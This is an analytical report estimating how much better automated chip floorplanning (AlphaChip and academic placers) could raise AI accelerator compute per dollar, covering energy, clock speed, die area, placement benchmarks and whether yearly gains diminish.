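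Accelerators also draw only part of a data centre's power. Epoch AI estimates that at peak operation, the rest of the servers, the network, cooling and electrical losses add 1.44 watts for each watt the graphics processors draw, so the processors account for 41% of the site's power. If cooling and losses fall in proportion to the equipment's power use, about 57% of the energy bill scales with the accelerators' power use. Some of the accelerators' power goes to memory, and the logic die's floorplan doesn't affect that share.

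Together, these steps greatly reduce the saving. Even if a new layout cut an entire accelerator's power by 4%, which is the figure for the first of Google's five TPU blocks, compute per dollar would rise by only about 0.16%.

### The timing channel

A layout raises the clock speed only if it shortens the slowest path or lets designers repair that path more effectively. If wires cause half the delay on that path and all of them become 6% shorter, the delay falls by 3% and the clock can run about 3% faster. But a 6% cut in a block's total wirelength may leave its slowest path unchanged. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, wirelength was almost unrelated to timing. A block whose layout was not improved can also limit the clock speed. Designers often fix the target speed before layout begins, in which case better timing reduces the number of repairs but doesn't raise the speed.

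*System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026) simulates two versions of an AI accelerator with a 32 × 32 grid of arithmetic units. One version uses a future transistor design that stacks the two basic types of transistor on top of each other. It needed 12% less wire than the other version and ran 28.8% faster at equal power, mainly because better routing outweighed its slower logic cells. This suggests that wiring can considerably limit an accelerator's speed. However, the transistors and the manufacturing process changed along with the wiring, so the result doesn't show how much a better floorplan would gain on an existing process.

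A faster clock doesn't help while the arithmetic units wait for external memory or for results from other accelerators. If the clock limits a fraction x of the running time and its speed rises by a fraction g, throughput rises by

t = 1 ÷ (1 − x + x ÷ (1 + g)) − 1,

which is roughly x × g for small gains. The fraction x varies with the model and the training software. Epoch AI lists memory and network bandwidth among the reasons that real performance can differ substantially from a chip's specification.

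A faster clock also uses more power, because f appears in the power equation. Designers can take a layout gain as lower power at the old speed, or use some or all of the saved power to run faster. Counting both the full energy saving and the full speed gain would overstate the benefit.

### First case: 6% less wire in the treated blocks

The first case starts from a 6% cut in wirelength, measured only in the blocks that the new method lays out, and assumes no change in die area. Of the low, middle and high columns, the low one combines assumptions that all favor a small gain, and the high one combines assumptions that all favor a large gain. Their results therefore mark the edges of a plausible range rather than likely outcomes.

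| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power saved per 1% of wire saved | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Treated blocks' share of the logic dies' power | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Logic dies' share of the accelerator's power | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the energy bill that follows the accelerator's power | 41% | 57% | 57% |
| Energy's share of total cost | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| **Gain in compute per dollar from saving energy only** | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.16% |
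| Possible rise in clock speed | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Share of running time that the clock limits | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| **Gain in compute per dollar with the faster clock** | 0.002% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

In the middle column, 6% less wire cuts power by 1.2% in the treated blocks, 0.6% in the logic dies and 0.45% in the whole accelerator. The site uses 0.26% less energy, which lowers the total cost by 0.02%. The assumed 1% rise in clock speed increases compute per dollar far more, even though the clock limits only half the running time. Clock speed would rise that much if wires caused half the delay on the slowest path and became 2% shorter, a third of the average cut.

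The result therefore depends almost entirely on the clock assumption, which is the least certain one. If the design team keeps its original clock target, the gain in the middle column falls from 0.5% to 0.02%. Even the high result, 2.7%, equals less than four weeks of progress at the trend of 49% per year. The engineer who answered Kokotajlo doubted that better floorplans would raise performance by 1%, and the middle column supports that doubt, at least for wirelength gains of this size.

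The energy saving depends heavily on the share of blocks that use AlphaChip layouts. Google used them for 10 to 25 blocks in its recent TPUs, and a chip has dozens of blocks, some of them repeated many times. A layout for a heavily repeated arithmetic block would affect much more of the die than one for a block that appears once. Google hasn't published what fraction of a TPU's power the AlphaChip blocks use, so the assumed range is wide. Even using AlphaChip for most of the blocks may not raise the clock speed if one of the others contains the slowest path.

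### Second case: a logic die that is 10% smaller

The second case makes the ambitious assumption that the whole logic die needs 10% less area for the same circuit. AlphaChip saved 2.6% of the area of Google's five published blocks, and only 0.3% excluding the exceptional second block.

If the designers shrink the die, the results depend on yield and on who keeps the saving:

| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
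|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of the original die | no loss from defects | 60% | 40% |
| Cut in the cost of a working die | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| Who receives the saving | vendor | buyer, who pays the selling price less the saving | chip's owner, who pays production cost |
| **Gain in compute per dollar** | 0% | 0.25% | 0.7% |

In the middle column, the two dies in each accelerator become about $175 cheaper. This saving is almost 3% of the production cost, but only half a percent of the selling price and a quarter of a percent of everything the buyer pays. In the high column, a poor initial yield increases the saving because it makes dies more expensive and gives smaller ones a larger advantage.

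Filling the free space produces larger gains. The same circuit now fits in 720 mm², so the remaining 80 mm² has room for 11% more arithmetic units, along with the smaller memories and wires that serve them. If the die is already at its power limit, the clock has to slow down when units are added. Voltage and clock speed have to rise and fall roughly together, so power varies with about the cube of the clock speed. With 11% more units, the clock has to slow by about 3.5%, and peak throughput rises by 7.3%.

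| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit on the die | binding | binding | not binding |
| Rise in peak throughput | 7.3% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Share of running time that on-chip arithmetic limits | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| **Gain in compute per dollar** | 1.4% | 3.5% | 9.5% |

These estimates hold the accelerator's price constant, and the high column subtracts the cost of the extra electricity. The high estimate is the only result in either case that comes close to Kokotajlo's 10%. It assumes that the layout frees a tenth of the die's area, that power is not a limit, and that memory and communication rarely slow training. Arithmetic units also come in large regular arrays, so designers can't always turn scattered gaps into another usable unit. They would have to know early enough that the space would be available, because adding units changes the netlist and requires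 another round of verification.

The middle result of 3.5% is still fourteen times what a buyer gains from shrinking the die. Saving area can therefore be the most valuable layout improvement, if designers use the saved area for more computation. The same calculation gives a gain of about 0.9% for AlphaChip's combined saving of 2.6%, and 0.1% for a saving of 0.3%.

### When the vendor keeps the saving

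If demand exceeds supply, Nvidia has little reason to pass a $175 saving on to buyers, so their training compute per dollar may not change. A vendor may also charge more for a chip whose die is filled with extra arithmetic units, so the buyer's gain could be smaller than 3.5%.

Nobody could detect a gain from floorplanning by watching the price of Nvidia's accelerators, because changes in gross margin can easily hide it. At a production cost of $6,400, reducing the margin from 80% to 79% would lower the price by about $1,500, nearly nine times the saving from the smaller dies. The true margin is uncertain by more than one percentage point. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia mostly sells B200s within larger systems, probably at lower margins than its chip-level estimate implies.

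Competition could later push sellers to pass the saving on to buyers, and a company that designs accelerators for its own use keeps it from the start. Even then, the high estimate of the gain from a smaller die is 0.7%, because the rest of the system costs much more than the logic dies.

### When power is scarce

Saving power reduces more than the energy bill, because a site that draws less power also needs less cooling and electrical equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of total spending, including 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers. A third of the $38 billion investment in Epoch AI's figures, spread over the life of the facility at Epoch's rate of 13% a year, is about $1.6 billion annually, or 19% of the yearly cost. If the cost of these systems falls in proportion to power, using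 1% less power at a new site saves about 0.26% of the total cost, compared with 0.07% from energy alone.

The operator of an existing site can't recover money already spent on electrical equipment, but if the site has reached its power limit, the operator can use the saved power to run more accelerators. If each server and its share of the overheads use 1% less power, the operator can install 1% more servers, which adds 0.6% to total cost because servers account for 60% of it. If other costs stay constant, compute per dollar rises by about 0.4%. This is an upper estimate because the extra servers also need network equipment.

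Power has become a constraint. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025, while hardware became only about 40% more energy-efficient, and new data centres are straining power grids. A developer that can't get more electricity at a reasonable price might value the additional computation well above its average cost.

When power is scarce, a power saving is worth up to about six times what it takes off the energy bill, but the saving is small. In the middle column of the first case, the site's power falls by 0.26%, and scarcity raises the resulting gain in compute per dollar from 0.02% to 0.1%. Under the high assumptions about power, the gain rises to about 0.6%. If memory is the scarce resource, however, the operator may have spare power and no accelerators to use it.

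### Why Google's price-performance doesn't measure AlphaChip

Google's TPU v6e, which contains AlphaChip layouts, offers 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100 in Epoch AI's data. Most of this advantage could come from how Epoch AI prices the chips, since it counts Google's at cost and Nvidia's at the selling price.

Nvidia's GB200, which uses the same generation of logic dies as the B200, offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar at its selling price. If its margin is also about 80%, pricing it at production cost would multiply this figure by five, to 8.8, putting it ahead of the TPU v6e. This comparison somewhat favours Nvidia, because Google's figure includes its partners' margin, but it shows that profit alone can account for a difference of this size.

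Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI also counts at cost, offers 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar, but Goldie and colleagues don't list it among the chips that use AlphaChip. Google's and Amazon's in-house chips therefore both have a large advantage when their costs are compared with Nvidia's prices.

TPUs and Nvidia chips also differ in the design of their arithmetic units, the amount of memory, and the manufacturing process. Even if floorplanning contributed the 2.7% in the high column of the first case, removing that gain would lower the TPU v6e's score only from 5.9 to about 5.7.

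## How far today's layouts are from the best possible

Kokotajlo expected the gains from automated floorplanning to shrink because designers would use up the easy improvements. How soon that happens depends partly on headroom, the distance between the best layout anyone has found and the best one possible. If today's layouts are within 2% of the optimum, even perfect software could improve them very little, but if they are 50% away, large gains could continue for years.

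### Why the optimum of a real chip is unknown

A placement program can compare the layouts it has tried, but it can't rule out a better one among the vast number it hasn't tried. *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2007) notes that on a real circuit nobody can tell how far any cell is from its nearest optimal position.

Researchers can still set limits, for example by calculating a wirelength that no layout can beat. Every net is shortest when its components sit side by side, so the sum of these minimum lengths is a lower bound for the whole circuit. But the nets often can't all be this short in the same layout. If four square cells of width 1 have a separate net between each pair, any one of the six nets can have a length of 1, so the lower bound is 6. The best arrangement is a 2 × 2 square, in which four nets have a length of 1 and the two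 diagonal ones have a length of 2, for a total of 8. Measured against the bound, this perfect layout looks a third too long. With thousands of nets, the bound can be much further below the best possible wirelength, so a large gap between a layout and the bound may be due more to a weak bound than to a poor layout.

Finding a better layout also sets a minimum on how much the old one could be improved. If a new program shortens a layout's wires by 10%, the old layout had at least that much room for improvement, and more if a still better layout exists.

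To measure the full gap between today's layouts and the best possible ones, researchers have to start with a layout and construct a circuit for which that layout is optimal.

### Artificial circuits with a known best layout

Chang, Cong and Xie, in *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*, did this in 2003 with a set of circuits called PEKO, short for "placement example with known optimal wirelength". Their program takes two things from a real circuit: the number of cells, and how many nets there are of each size. It packs equal square cells into a nearly square block without gaps, then adds the nets one at a time, largest first. To make a net with n endpoints, it picks one of the cells with the fewest connections and joins n cells in the most compact rectangle that includes it. The half-perimeter wirelength of this net is

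⌈√n⌉ + ⌈n ÷ ⌈√n⌉⌉ − 2,

where the brackets mean rounding up. No arrangement of n separate cells gives a smaller value. Since every net has its minimum length, the total is also the minimum.

In the researchers' example, nine cells form a 3 × 3 square. Six nets join two cells each and have length 1. Four more nets, two joining three cells each and two joining four, have length 2. The total length is 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 14. The researchers then give a placer the netlist without the positions and see how close the total length of its layout is to 14.

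Chang and colleagues built 18 circuits with 12,506 to 210,341 cells, modelled on IBM designs, and ran four placers once on each. The best placer, an academic program called mPL, produced layouts with on average 46% more wire than the optimum. Layouts from QPlace, Cadence's commercial tool at the time, had 84% more, and those from the academic placers Dragon and Capo had 109% and 138% more. On circuits ten times larger, the average excess was 4 to 25 percentage points higher, counting only the circuits that each placer could finish.

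Cong and colleagues report that newer placers had reduced the excess on PEKO circuits to between 12% and 40% by 2007. But they warn that, unlike real circuits, PEKO circuits have cells that are all the same size, a best layout with no empty space, and only short nets. Real chips have macros that get in the way and some nets that must cross long distances. PEKO also ignores timing and whether the router could complete the wiring. A commercial placer that spreads cells out to leave room for wires therefore scores badly on PEKO, even if that would be the right decision on a real chip.

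To see how much these simplifications matter, Cong and colleagues built two more realistic sets. For PEKO-MC, they took real circuits that a placer had already laid out, kept the positions and changed some of the connections until the layout was optimal. They used chains of nets that lead from one fixed point to another without turning back. If the two points are 10 units apart horizontally and 6 vertically, the chain is 16 units long, and moving the cells along it can't shorten it. About 60% to 70% of the nets stayed as they were in the original circuit. The three placers they tested on these circuits produced layouts no more than 7% above the optimum.

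Cong and colleagues think this test is easy. Many cells can slide along a chain without changing its length, so a placer can choose among many equally good positions. The result may therefore not mean that placers are almost perfect on realistic circuits.

PEKO-MS adds macros and empty space but mostly returns to short nets. Its reference layouts are not quite optimal, but most are provably within 3% of the optimum and all are within 8%. The placers did much worse on PEKO-MS. The table gives the results for each test.

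| Circuits | Placers tested | Wire in excess of the reference layout |
|---|---|---|
| PEKO | four placers, 2003 | 46% to 138%, depending on the placer |
| PEKO | newer placers, by 2007 | about 12% to 40% |
| PEKO-MC, with long nets | three academic placers | at most 7% |
| PEKO-MS, with macros and empty space | nine academic placers, 2007 | 85% on average, 20% for the best placer |

At least 90% of the macro area in this last test was fixed in its reference position. The placers therefore produced most of the excess wire while arranging standard cells, so the test provides little information about macro placement, the main part of automated floorplanning.

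A smaller experiment by Cong and colleagues helps explain why the results vary so much. They built artificial versions of ibm01, an old IBM test circuit. When all the nets were short, the layouts from two of the better placers, APlace and mPL, had about 30% more wire than necessary. When the researchers added chains of long nets, which made up about a seventh of the nets but more than half of the wire, the excess fell to 10% for APlace and 13% for mPL. It would fall by about this much if the long nets were nearly optimal and the short ones were still 30% too long. Most of the waste therefore seems to come from small errors in very many short nets.

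These errors are hard to repair. Cong and colleagues plotted the distance from each component to its best position and found that whole groups had shifted in the same direction. Moving one component or rearranging a small area can't correct such a shift.

A real circuit has both long and short nets, so its room for improvement could be anywhere between the PEKO-MC and PEKO-MS results. The tests predate RePlAce, DREAMPlace and AlphaChip, so they can't show how far current placers are from the optimum. *Advancing Placement*, an essay about the future of the field, still lists measuring progress towards the optimum as work to be done.

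### The 2026 macro placement challenge

A recent competition provides a minimum estimate of the headroom for newer placers, though only on a proxy. Partcl, a chip-design company, and Hudson River Trading, a trading firm, offered $20,000 for better macro placement algorithms in their *macro place challenge 2026* (2026). Entrants had to place the macros of 17 circuits derived from IBM designs without overlaps, taking at most an hour for each circuit. One circuit, ibm01, has 246 macros, the largest 33 times the size of the smallest. The entry with the lowest average proxy cost, a weighted sum of wirelength, density and congestion, would win the first stage.

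The organisers took their baseline figures from the assessment by Cheng and colleagues. The figure for the winning entry comes from *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* by Naveen Venkat, a member of the team, who says it is the score on the competition's verified leaderboard.

| Method | Average proxy cost | Compared with RePlAce |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 2.13 | 46% higher |
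| RePlAce | 1.46 | – |
| Archgen | 0.95 | 35% lower |

RePlAce's layouts therefore score at least 53% higher than the best possible ones on this measure, where lower is better. The gap may be larger, since nobody knows the lowest possible score for these circuits.

Archgen's program generated several starting layouts for each circuit, some with an existing placer called Xplace. It then made small changes and kept only those that lowered the proxy cost. According to Venkat, the program tried about 11.7 million changes in its GPU runs and kept 2% of them. The team's earliest version scored between 1.4 and 1.5, about the same as RePlAce, so most of the advantage came from the long search that followed.

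That search directly minimised the measure the organisers used to judge entries. RePlAce's basic method minimises a combination of wirelength and density, without the proxy's congestion estimate. Some of the 35% therefore reflects a difference in goals, and RePlAce might have done considerably better if its developers had designed it for this competition.

Venkat also gives the three terms of the proxy cost for a late version of the program, before the weights of 0.5 for density and congestion:

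| Term | Value | Contribution to cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.076 | 0.076 | 8% |
| Density | 0.519 | 0.260 | 27% |
| Congestion | 1.252 | 0.626 | 65% |
| Total | | 0.962 | 100% |

Even if the wires had no length, the proxy cost would fall by only 8%, so any large improvement from this point would have to come from lower congestion and density. But congestion matters to a chip designer mainly when it forces wires to take detours or prevents the router from finishing. Once there is enough room for all the wires, reducing congestion further may not help the designer, but it still lowers the proxy cost just as much.

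The program also lowered congestion by moving clusters of standard cells, which the competition allowed to overlap. Software that runs later in the design process places every standard cell again, so any improvement from the clusters' positions could disappear.

The test circuits also limit what we can conclude from the result. They are the same 17 older circuits on which RePlAce did well before finishing last on modern designs. Commercial tools cannot read their files, so nobody can check whether Archgen's layouts would lead to faster or more efficient chips. The team also tuned its program on the circuits used to score it, so the program might do less well on new ones.

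The competition's second stage could answer some of these questions. Partcl and Hudson River Trading planned to run the top seven entries through the OpenROAD tools on designs in a 45-nanometre process, including one or two that the entrants had not seen. They would score the finished layouts on worst and total lateness and on area. Venkat gives no results from this stage, and it is unclear whether the organisers have published any. The scoring leaves out power, so even complete results would only partly show what a chip costs to run.

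### A placer for AI accelerators

The layouts of AI accelerators might have more room for improvement than those of other chips because many accelerators contain a large grid of identical arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours. A placer that works only from the list of connections can scatter the parts of one unit among the others, although an engineer would see at once that they belong together.

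Kahng and Wang (2024), in *DG-RePlAce*, modified RePlAce to use this structure. Their program first groups the components into clusters that should stay close together. It then adds an artificial connection between clusters that exchange data, with a strength of

number of bits ÷ 2^h,

where h is the number of registers on the shortest path between them. A 64-bit connection through two registers therefore has a strength of 64 ÷ 4 = 16. If h is more than 4, the program adds no connection. It positions the clusters first and the individual components afterwards. During this second step, an extra force holds each cluster together but gradually weakens, so that the components can spread out.

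Kahng and Wang tested the program on several accelerator designs in a commercial 12-nanometre process and measured the results after routing. On average, its layouts had 10% less wire than RePlAce's and 7% less than DREAMPlace's. Total lateness was 31% lower than RePlAce's and 34% lower than DREAMPlace's. On one design, DREAMPlace had mixed the parts of one processing unit with those of others, and the new program did better on wirelength, power and timing.

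On another accelerator, DREAMPlace's layout had much less wire than RePlAce's but used only slightly less power. Kahng and Wang explain that 67% of this design's power went into leakage and activity inside the cells, which shorter wires do not reduce directly. A layout may therefore have much more wire than the best possible one but use only slightly more power, especially if the design consists mostly of memories.

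The new program was also not the best on every design. Hier-RTLMP, the older macro placer in OpenROAD, got better timing than the new program on an accelerator whose macros took up relatively little of the area. On MemPool Group, a large design that is not an AI accelerator, the new program's layout had better timing than DREAMPlace's but used 3% more wire.

These results suggest that at least 7% to 10% of the wire in RePlAce's and DREAMPlace's layouts of typical accelerator designs was avoidable. However, a chip company would probably start from a better layout than either program produces. Cheng and colleagues compared RePlAce with Cadence's placer on the same 12-nanometre versions of BlackParrot and MemPool Group that they used to assess AlphaChip. Cadence's layouts used about 2% less power than RePlAce's for BlackParrot and about 7% less for MemPool Group. A new academic placer that improved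 on RePlAce by these amounts would only match a tool that companies can already buy.

The reported gains from GOALPlace, the placer that learns suitable cell densities from finished layouts, depend heavily on the baseline. Its abstract in SIGDA's *2025 University Demonstration at Design Automation Conference* (2025) reports 5% less wire, 30% less worst lateness and 60% less total lateness than leading academic placers, but claims only to match or exceed the layout quality of commercial tools. The academic comparison therefore greatly overstates what a company with a commercial tool could gain.

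### Improving on existing macro positions

*RollPlace* tests macro placement more directly, because Zhou and colleagues started from the macro positions supplied with six older test circuits. Their program changed these positions step by step, used DREAMPlace to place the standard cells, and measured the wirelength of the complete layout. For comparison, they ran DREAMPlace with the macros in their original positions.

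Changing the macro positions shortened the wires on all six circuits, by 18% on one, almost 10% on another, and 2% to 4% on the remaining four. The original layouts could therefore have been improved by at least this much. These reductions are in half-perimeter wirelength, so they don't show whether the changes would also have improved power or timing.

Other recent placers made the complete layouts worse. On the circuit adaptec1, a learned placer called EfficientPlace used 57% less wire between macros than DREAMPlace did. But once the standard cells were placed, the complete layout had 49% more wire than one with the original macro positions. Researchers who measured only the wire between macros would have concluded that there was enormous room for improvement.

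Zhou and colleagues also ran 19 designs through the OpenROAD tools and ranked five placers on each. *RollPlace* had the best average rank for wirelength, congestion and area, but Hier-RTLMP had the best for timing and power. Average ranks don't show how large the differences are, but they suggest that a newer placer can reduce wirelength a good deal without improving timing or power, which matter more to a chip's owner.

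### Headroom on a commercial AI chip

Unlike in nearly all these test cases, engineers have already spent months improving the layouts of commercial AI chips with commercial tools. The closest evidence for such chips is still Google's comparison of AlphaChip with its own engineers. AlphaChip saved 12% of the power on one TPU block but only about 1% on the other four combined, so at least one layout still had substantial room for improvement after months of expert work.

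Those figures are minimums, because AlphaChip's layouts were probably not optimal either. On open designs, Cadence's layouts used about 3% less power on average than AlphaChip's. Many commercial blocks could probably use a few percent less power, and an occasional one much less, but no published experiment has measured how far the layout of a chip of this kind is from the optimum.

A company could narrow the uncertainty without manufacturing anything. It could take a few dozen blocks with finished layouts, run several placers on each for a week, and compare the best results with the finished layouts at the same clock speed. This would still give only a minimum for the possible improvement, but it would be measured on the company's own circuits and against its own layouts. The company could also rewire some of its layouts, using Cong and colleagues' method, to obtain circuits with realistic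 macros and a known best wirelength.

Even large cuts in wirelength would raise training compute per dollar only slightly. Suppose commercial layouts had 20% more wire than necessary, as the best placer's layouts did on the PEKO-MS circuits, and perfect software removed the excess. Wirelength would fall by about 17%. Under the middle assumptions of the earlier 6% case, the energy saving would raise compute per dollar by 0.05%, or by 0.1% if the software improved every block. If the wires on the slowest path again shortened by a third as much as the average wire, the clock could run almost 3% faster, which would add about 1.4%. Together, these gains would equal roughly two weeks of progress at the trend of 49% a year.

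## Whether each year's gain is smaller than the last

Kokotajlo's third premise is that each year's gain is half the previous one. This is a claim about how quickly layouts improve, which headroom doesn't determine, though it limits how much they can still improve. The premise is one form of "diminishing returns", a phrase that covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

### What diminishing returns can mean

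"Diminishing returns" can mean that each extra hour of search improves a layout less than the hour before, that each year adds less than the last, or only that the total gain has a limit. Kokotajlo's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% is a claim about yearly gains, and because each gain is half the previous one, it also implies a limit on the total.

Yearly gains can hold steady even as effort becomes less productive. Suppose a chip's performance rises by 1% whenever the layout software tries ten times as many candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 100 takes 90 more, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more, so each extra candidate adds less performance. But a company that tries ten times as many every year still gains 1% every year, with no limit on the total as long as the rule holds. Yearly gains can also shrink when effort is as productive as before, for example if a company halves its layout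 team every year while each remaining engineer achieves as much as ever.

Shrinking yearly gains don't guarantee a limit on the total either. If year n brings a gain of 10% ÷ n, the series runs 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. These gains add up to 29% after ten years and 52% after a hundred, and their sum eventually passes any number, whereas Kokotajlo's never add up to more than 20%. Both series start with 10% and 5%, so results from the first two years could not distinguish them.

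A limit on the total gain is little help in predicting the next few years. If 20% is available in total, designers might gain 1% in the first year, 3% in the second and 6% in the third. The gains must eventually become small, but the limit doesn't determine when. Effort also may not become gradually less productive. If a program repairs faults worth 0.1% each, every repair adds the same gain until no faults remain.

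For a fixed circuit, the total gain is limited, because no layout can use less wire than the best possible one. In tests by Cong and colleagues, the best placer of 2007 still used about 20% more wire than a layout known to be nearly optimal. Closing such a gap at 1% a year would take almost two decades, so the limit alone doesn't show whether yearly gains shrink.

### The best of many random layouts

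The simplest way to search is to produce N layouts at random and keep the best. If their quality is normally distributed, the expected best depends only on N and the standard deviation. The last column of the table shows this calculation for AlphaChip's layouts of the Ariane processor, where power had a standard deviation of 0.5% between runs.

| Layouts tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Added by the tenfold increase | Power saved on Ariane, compared with an average layout |
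|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | – | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 1.9% |

Trying more layouts has diminishing returns. The first ten layouts save 0.8%, and the last 9,000 add only 0.3%. Each extra layout between 10 and 100 saves about 160 times as much as one between 1,000 and 10,000. But if a company tried ten times as many layouts each year as the year before, its yearly gains would shrink more slowly than Kokotajlo's. The fourth year's gain would still be more than 80% of the third's.

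The normal distribution is only an approximation, and a poor one for very long searches, because it has no upper limit. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a comparison of search methods, reports the length of the wires between macros in DREAMPlace's layouts of six test circuits. The spread between runs ranges from 0.7% to 43% of the average. If the spread is a standard deviation, the formula fails badly for the most variable circuit, predicting that the best of 100 layouts would have a negative wire length.

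Random sampling also makes no use of earlier attempts. Xue, Kai and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping Local Optima in Global Placement*, tested a method that does. They took a finished DREAMPlace layout, moved each macro in turn to the position that added the least wire, ran DREAMPlace again from there, and repeated the cycle. For comparison, they ran DREAMPlace the same number of times from random starts and kept the best layout. The first method's layouts used 34% less wire on the circuit adaptec4, 16% less on adaptec1 and 7% less on adaptec3, but 10% more on adaptec2 and 1% more on bigblue1. On several circuits it found very good layouts within five rounds. Using earlier attempts can therefore make a search much more productive, though not reliably, and later rounds still tend to improve the layout less.

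AlphaChip's pre-training applies the same idea across chips. Learning from past designs could shift the whole distribution in the table upwards. If it raised the average by one standard deviation, the best of ten layouts would be as good as the best of a hundred without it. A company already trying 1,000 layouts would need to try about fifty times as many to get the same improvement from search alone, because extra search achieves so little at that point. Learning could therefore keep yearly gains from falling even though each search has diminishing returns. But a trained network may also produce similar layouts, which would narrow the spread and make extra attempts less useful. Much of the published benefit of pre-training is also that layouts are produced faster, which doesn't make the chip better.

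### Google's growing advantage over its engineers

Google's own figures suggest that the gains are not shrinking. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip's layouts used 3.2% less wire than human experts' layouts on TPU v5e and 6.2% less on Trillium. TPU v5p came between the two, but Google published its wire saving only as a bar in a chart in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Goldie and colleagues say that the margin over human experts widened with each generation, so the v5p figure must lie between 3.2% and 6.2%. The calculation below assumes 4.5%.

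An advantage over human engineers is a level, and only an increase in it adds to growth from one chip to the next. If AlphaChip saved 6% of the wire in every generation, each chip would be better than with a human layout, but chips would improve at the same rate as before. Let H₁ and H₂ be the wirelengths of human layouts in two successive generations, and a₁ and a₂ the fractions that AlphaChip saves. The wirelength of AlphaChip's layouts then changes by a factor of

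(H₂ ÷ H₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (1 − a₁).

The change from H₁ to H₂ would have happened without AlphaChip. The rest of the formula is AlphaChip's contribution, and it equals 1 if the advantage stays the same. For Trillium, the additional saving is 1 − 0.938 ÷ 0.955, or 1.8%.

| Chip | Tapeout | AlphaChip blocks | Wire saved, compared with human layouts | Added since the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
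| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | 4.5% (assumed) | 1.3% |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% | 1.8% |

The tapeouts were thirteen months apart, so the series is nearly yearly. The two later gains total 3.1% regardless of the v5p figure, so each is smaller than the initial 3.2%. Which of the two was larger depends on the figure assumed for v5p, and they would be equal if v5p had saved 4.7%.

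AlphaChip's advantage would have reached 5.5% by Trillium if each gain had been half the previous one, and the reported 6.2% if each had been 60% of the previous one. The figures are therefore compatible with gains that started much lower than Kokotajlo expected and shrank somewhat more slowly. They also measure wirelength, and a 3.2% reduction in wirelength is worth far less than a 3.2% gain in compute per dollar.

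Two published percentages are too few to establish a pattern, however. On the five TPU blocks in Google's 2021 article, AlphaChip's wire saving varied from block to block with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. With the same spread, averages over 10 and 25 blocks would have standard errors of 0.9 and 0.5 points. The rise from 3.2% to 6.2% is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The assumed rise from v5e to v5p is barely larger than its standard error.

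The trend also depends on where the series starts. On those five blocks, AlphaChip used 2.8% less wire than the layouts from TPU v4. If the series started with that gain, the gains would be 2.8%, 0.4%, 1.3% and 1.8%, so they would drop after the first and then grow.

The averages are also hard to compare across chips, because the blocks differ and Google chose which averages to publish. Its engineers may have used AlphaChip's layouts mainly on blocks where they were better, in which case the averages overstate the advantage on a typical block. The human layouts may also have changed, for example if engineers copied AlphaChip's ideas or spent less time on blocks they expected the software to handle. The last of these tapeouts was in 2022, and Google doesn't seem to have published comparable figures for later chips.

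The table also leaves out AlphaChip's spread to more blocks, which greatly affects the saving across a whole chip. Suppose each TPU had 50 blocks with equal amounts of wire, and AlphaChip laid out 10, then 15, then 25 of them. The saving across the chip would be 0.6%, then 1.4%, then 3.1%, so successive chips would gain about 0.6%, 0.7% and 1.8%. The last gain would be the largest for any v5p figure between 3.2% and 6.2%. By this measure, AlphaChip's yearly contribution was growing, but this growth can't continue for long. In the example, extending AlphaChip from half the blocks to all of them would save about another 3% once, and any later gain would have to come from better layouts.

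### The record on the ISPD benchmarks

Placement researchers have a longer public record. In 2005 the ISPD conference held a contest on circuits taken from real industrial chips. Nine academic programs took part, with no limit on computing time, and the organisers scored only half-perimeter wirelength (Nam, *ISPD 2005/2006 Placement Contest Updates*). APlace won, with wirelength 6% lower than the runner-up's. Later programs have used the same circuits, so we can follow their progress.

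The table gives the average wirelength on the six circuits of that contest, with APlace's result set to 100. The averages are this report's own calculations from the published figures for each circuit.

| Year | Placer | Average wirelength | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | APlace, tuned for each circuit | 100 | – |
| 2007 | mPL6 | 102.0 | +2.0% |
| 2013 | FFTPL | 98.7 | −3.2% |
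| by 2017 | best results before RePlAce | 93.3 | −5.5% |
| 2018 | RePlAce | 91.1 | −2.3% |

Results appear to get worse in 2007 because APlace's developers had tuned their program for each circuit, while mPL6 used the same settings throughout. *FFTPL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2013) ran a version of APlace without this tuning, and its wires were mostly 6% to 15% longer than in the contest. Tuning APlace had therefore gained about as much as the whole improvement in the table.

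The 2013 row understates the progress made by then. FFTPL was among the best programs of its time, but RQL, an older placer, produced shorter wires on two of the eight circuits in the full 2005 set. The large gain after 2013 therefore partly reflects which programs the table includes.

The average pace over many years is more reliable than the individual steps. RePlAce used 8.9% less wire than the tuned APlace had thirteen years earlier, an average improvement of 0.7% a year. On the full 2005 set, it used 10% less than mPL6 had eleven years earlier, or about 1% a year, with both tools using fixed settings. On the eight circuits from the 2006 contest, where overfilled regions add a penalty to the wirelength, RePlAce improved on mPL6 by 11%.

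Placement software kept improving at a modest pace for more than a decade from 2005, whereas nearly all the progress would have come in the first few years if the gain had halved each year. This is evidence against rapid halving as a general rule for such software, but it doesn't support gains anywhere near 10% a year.

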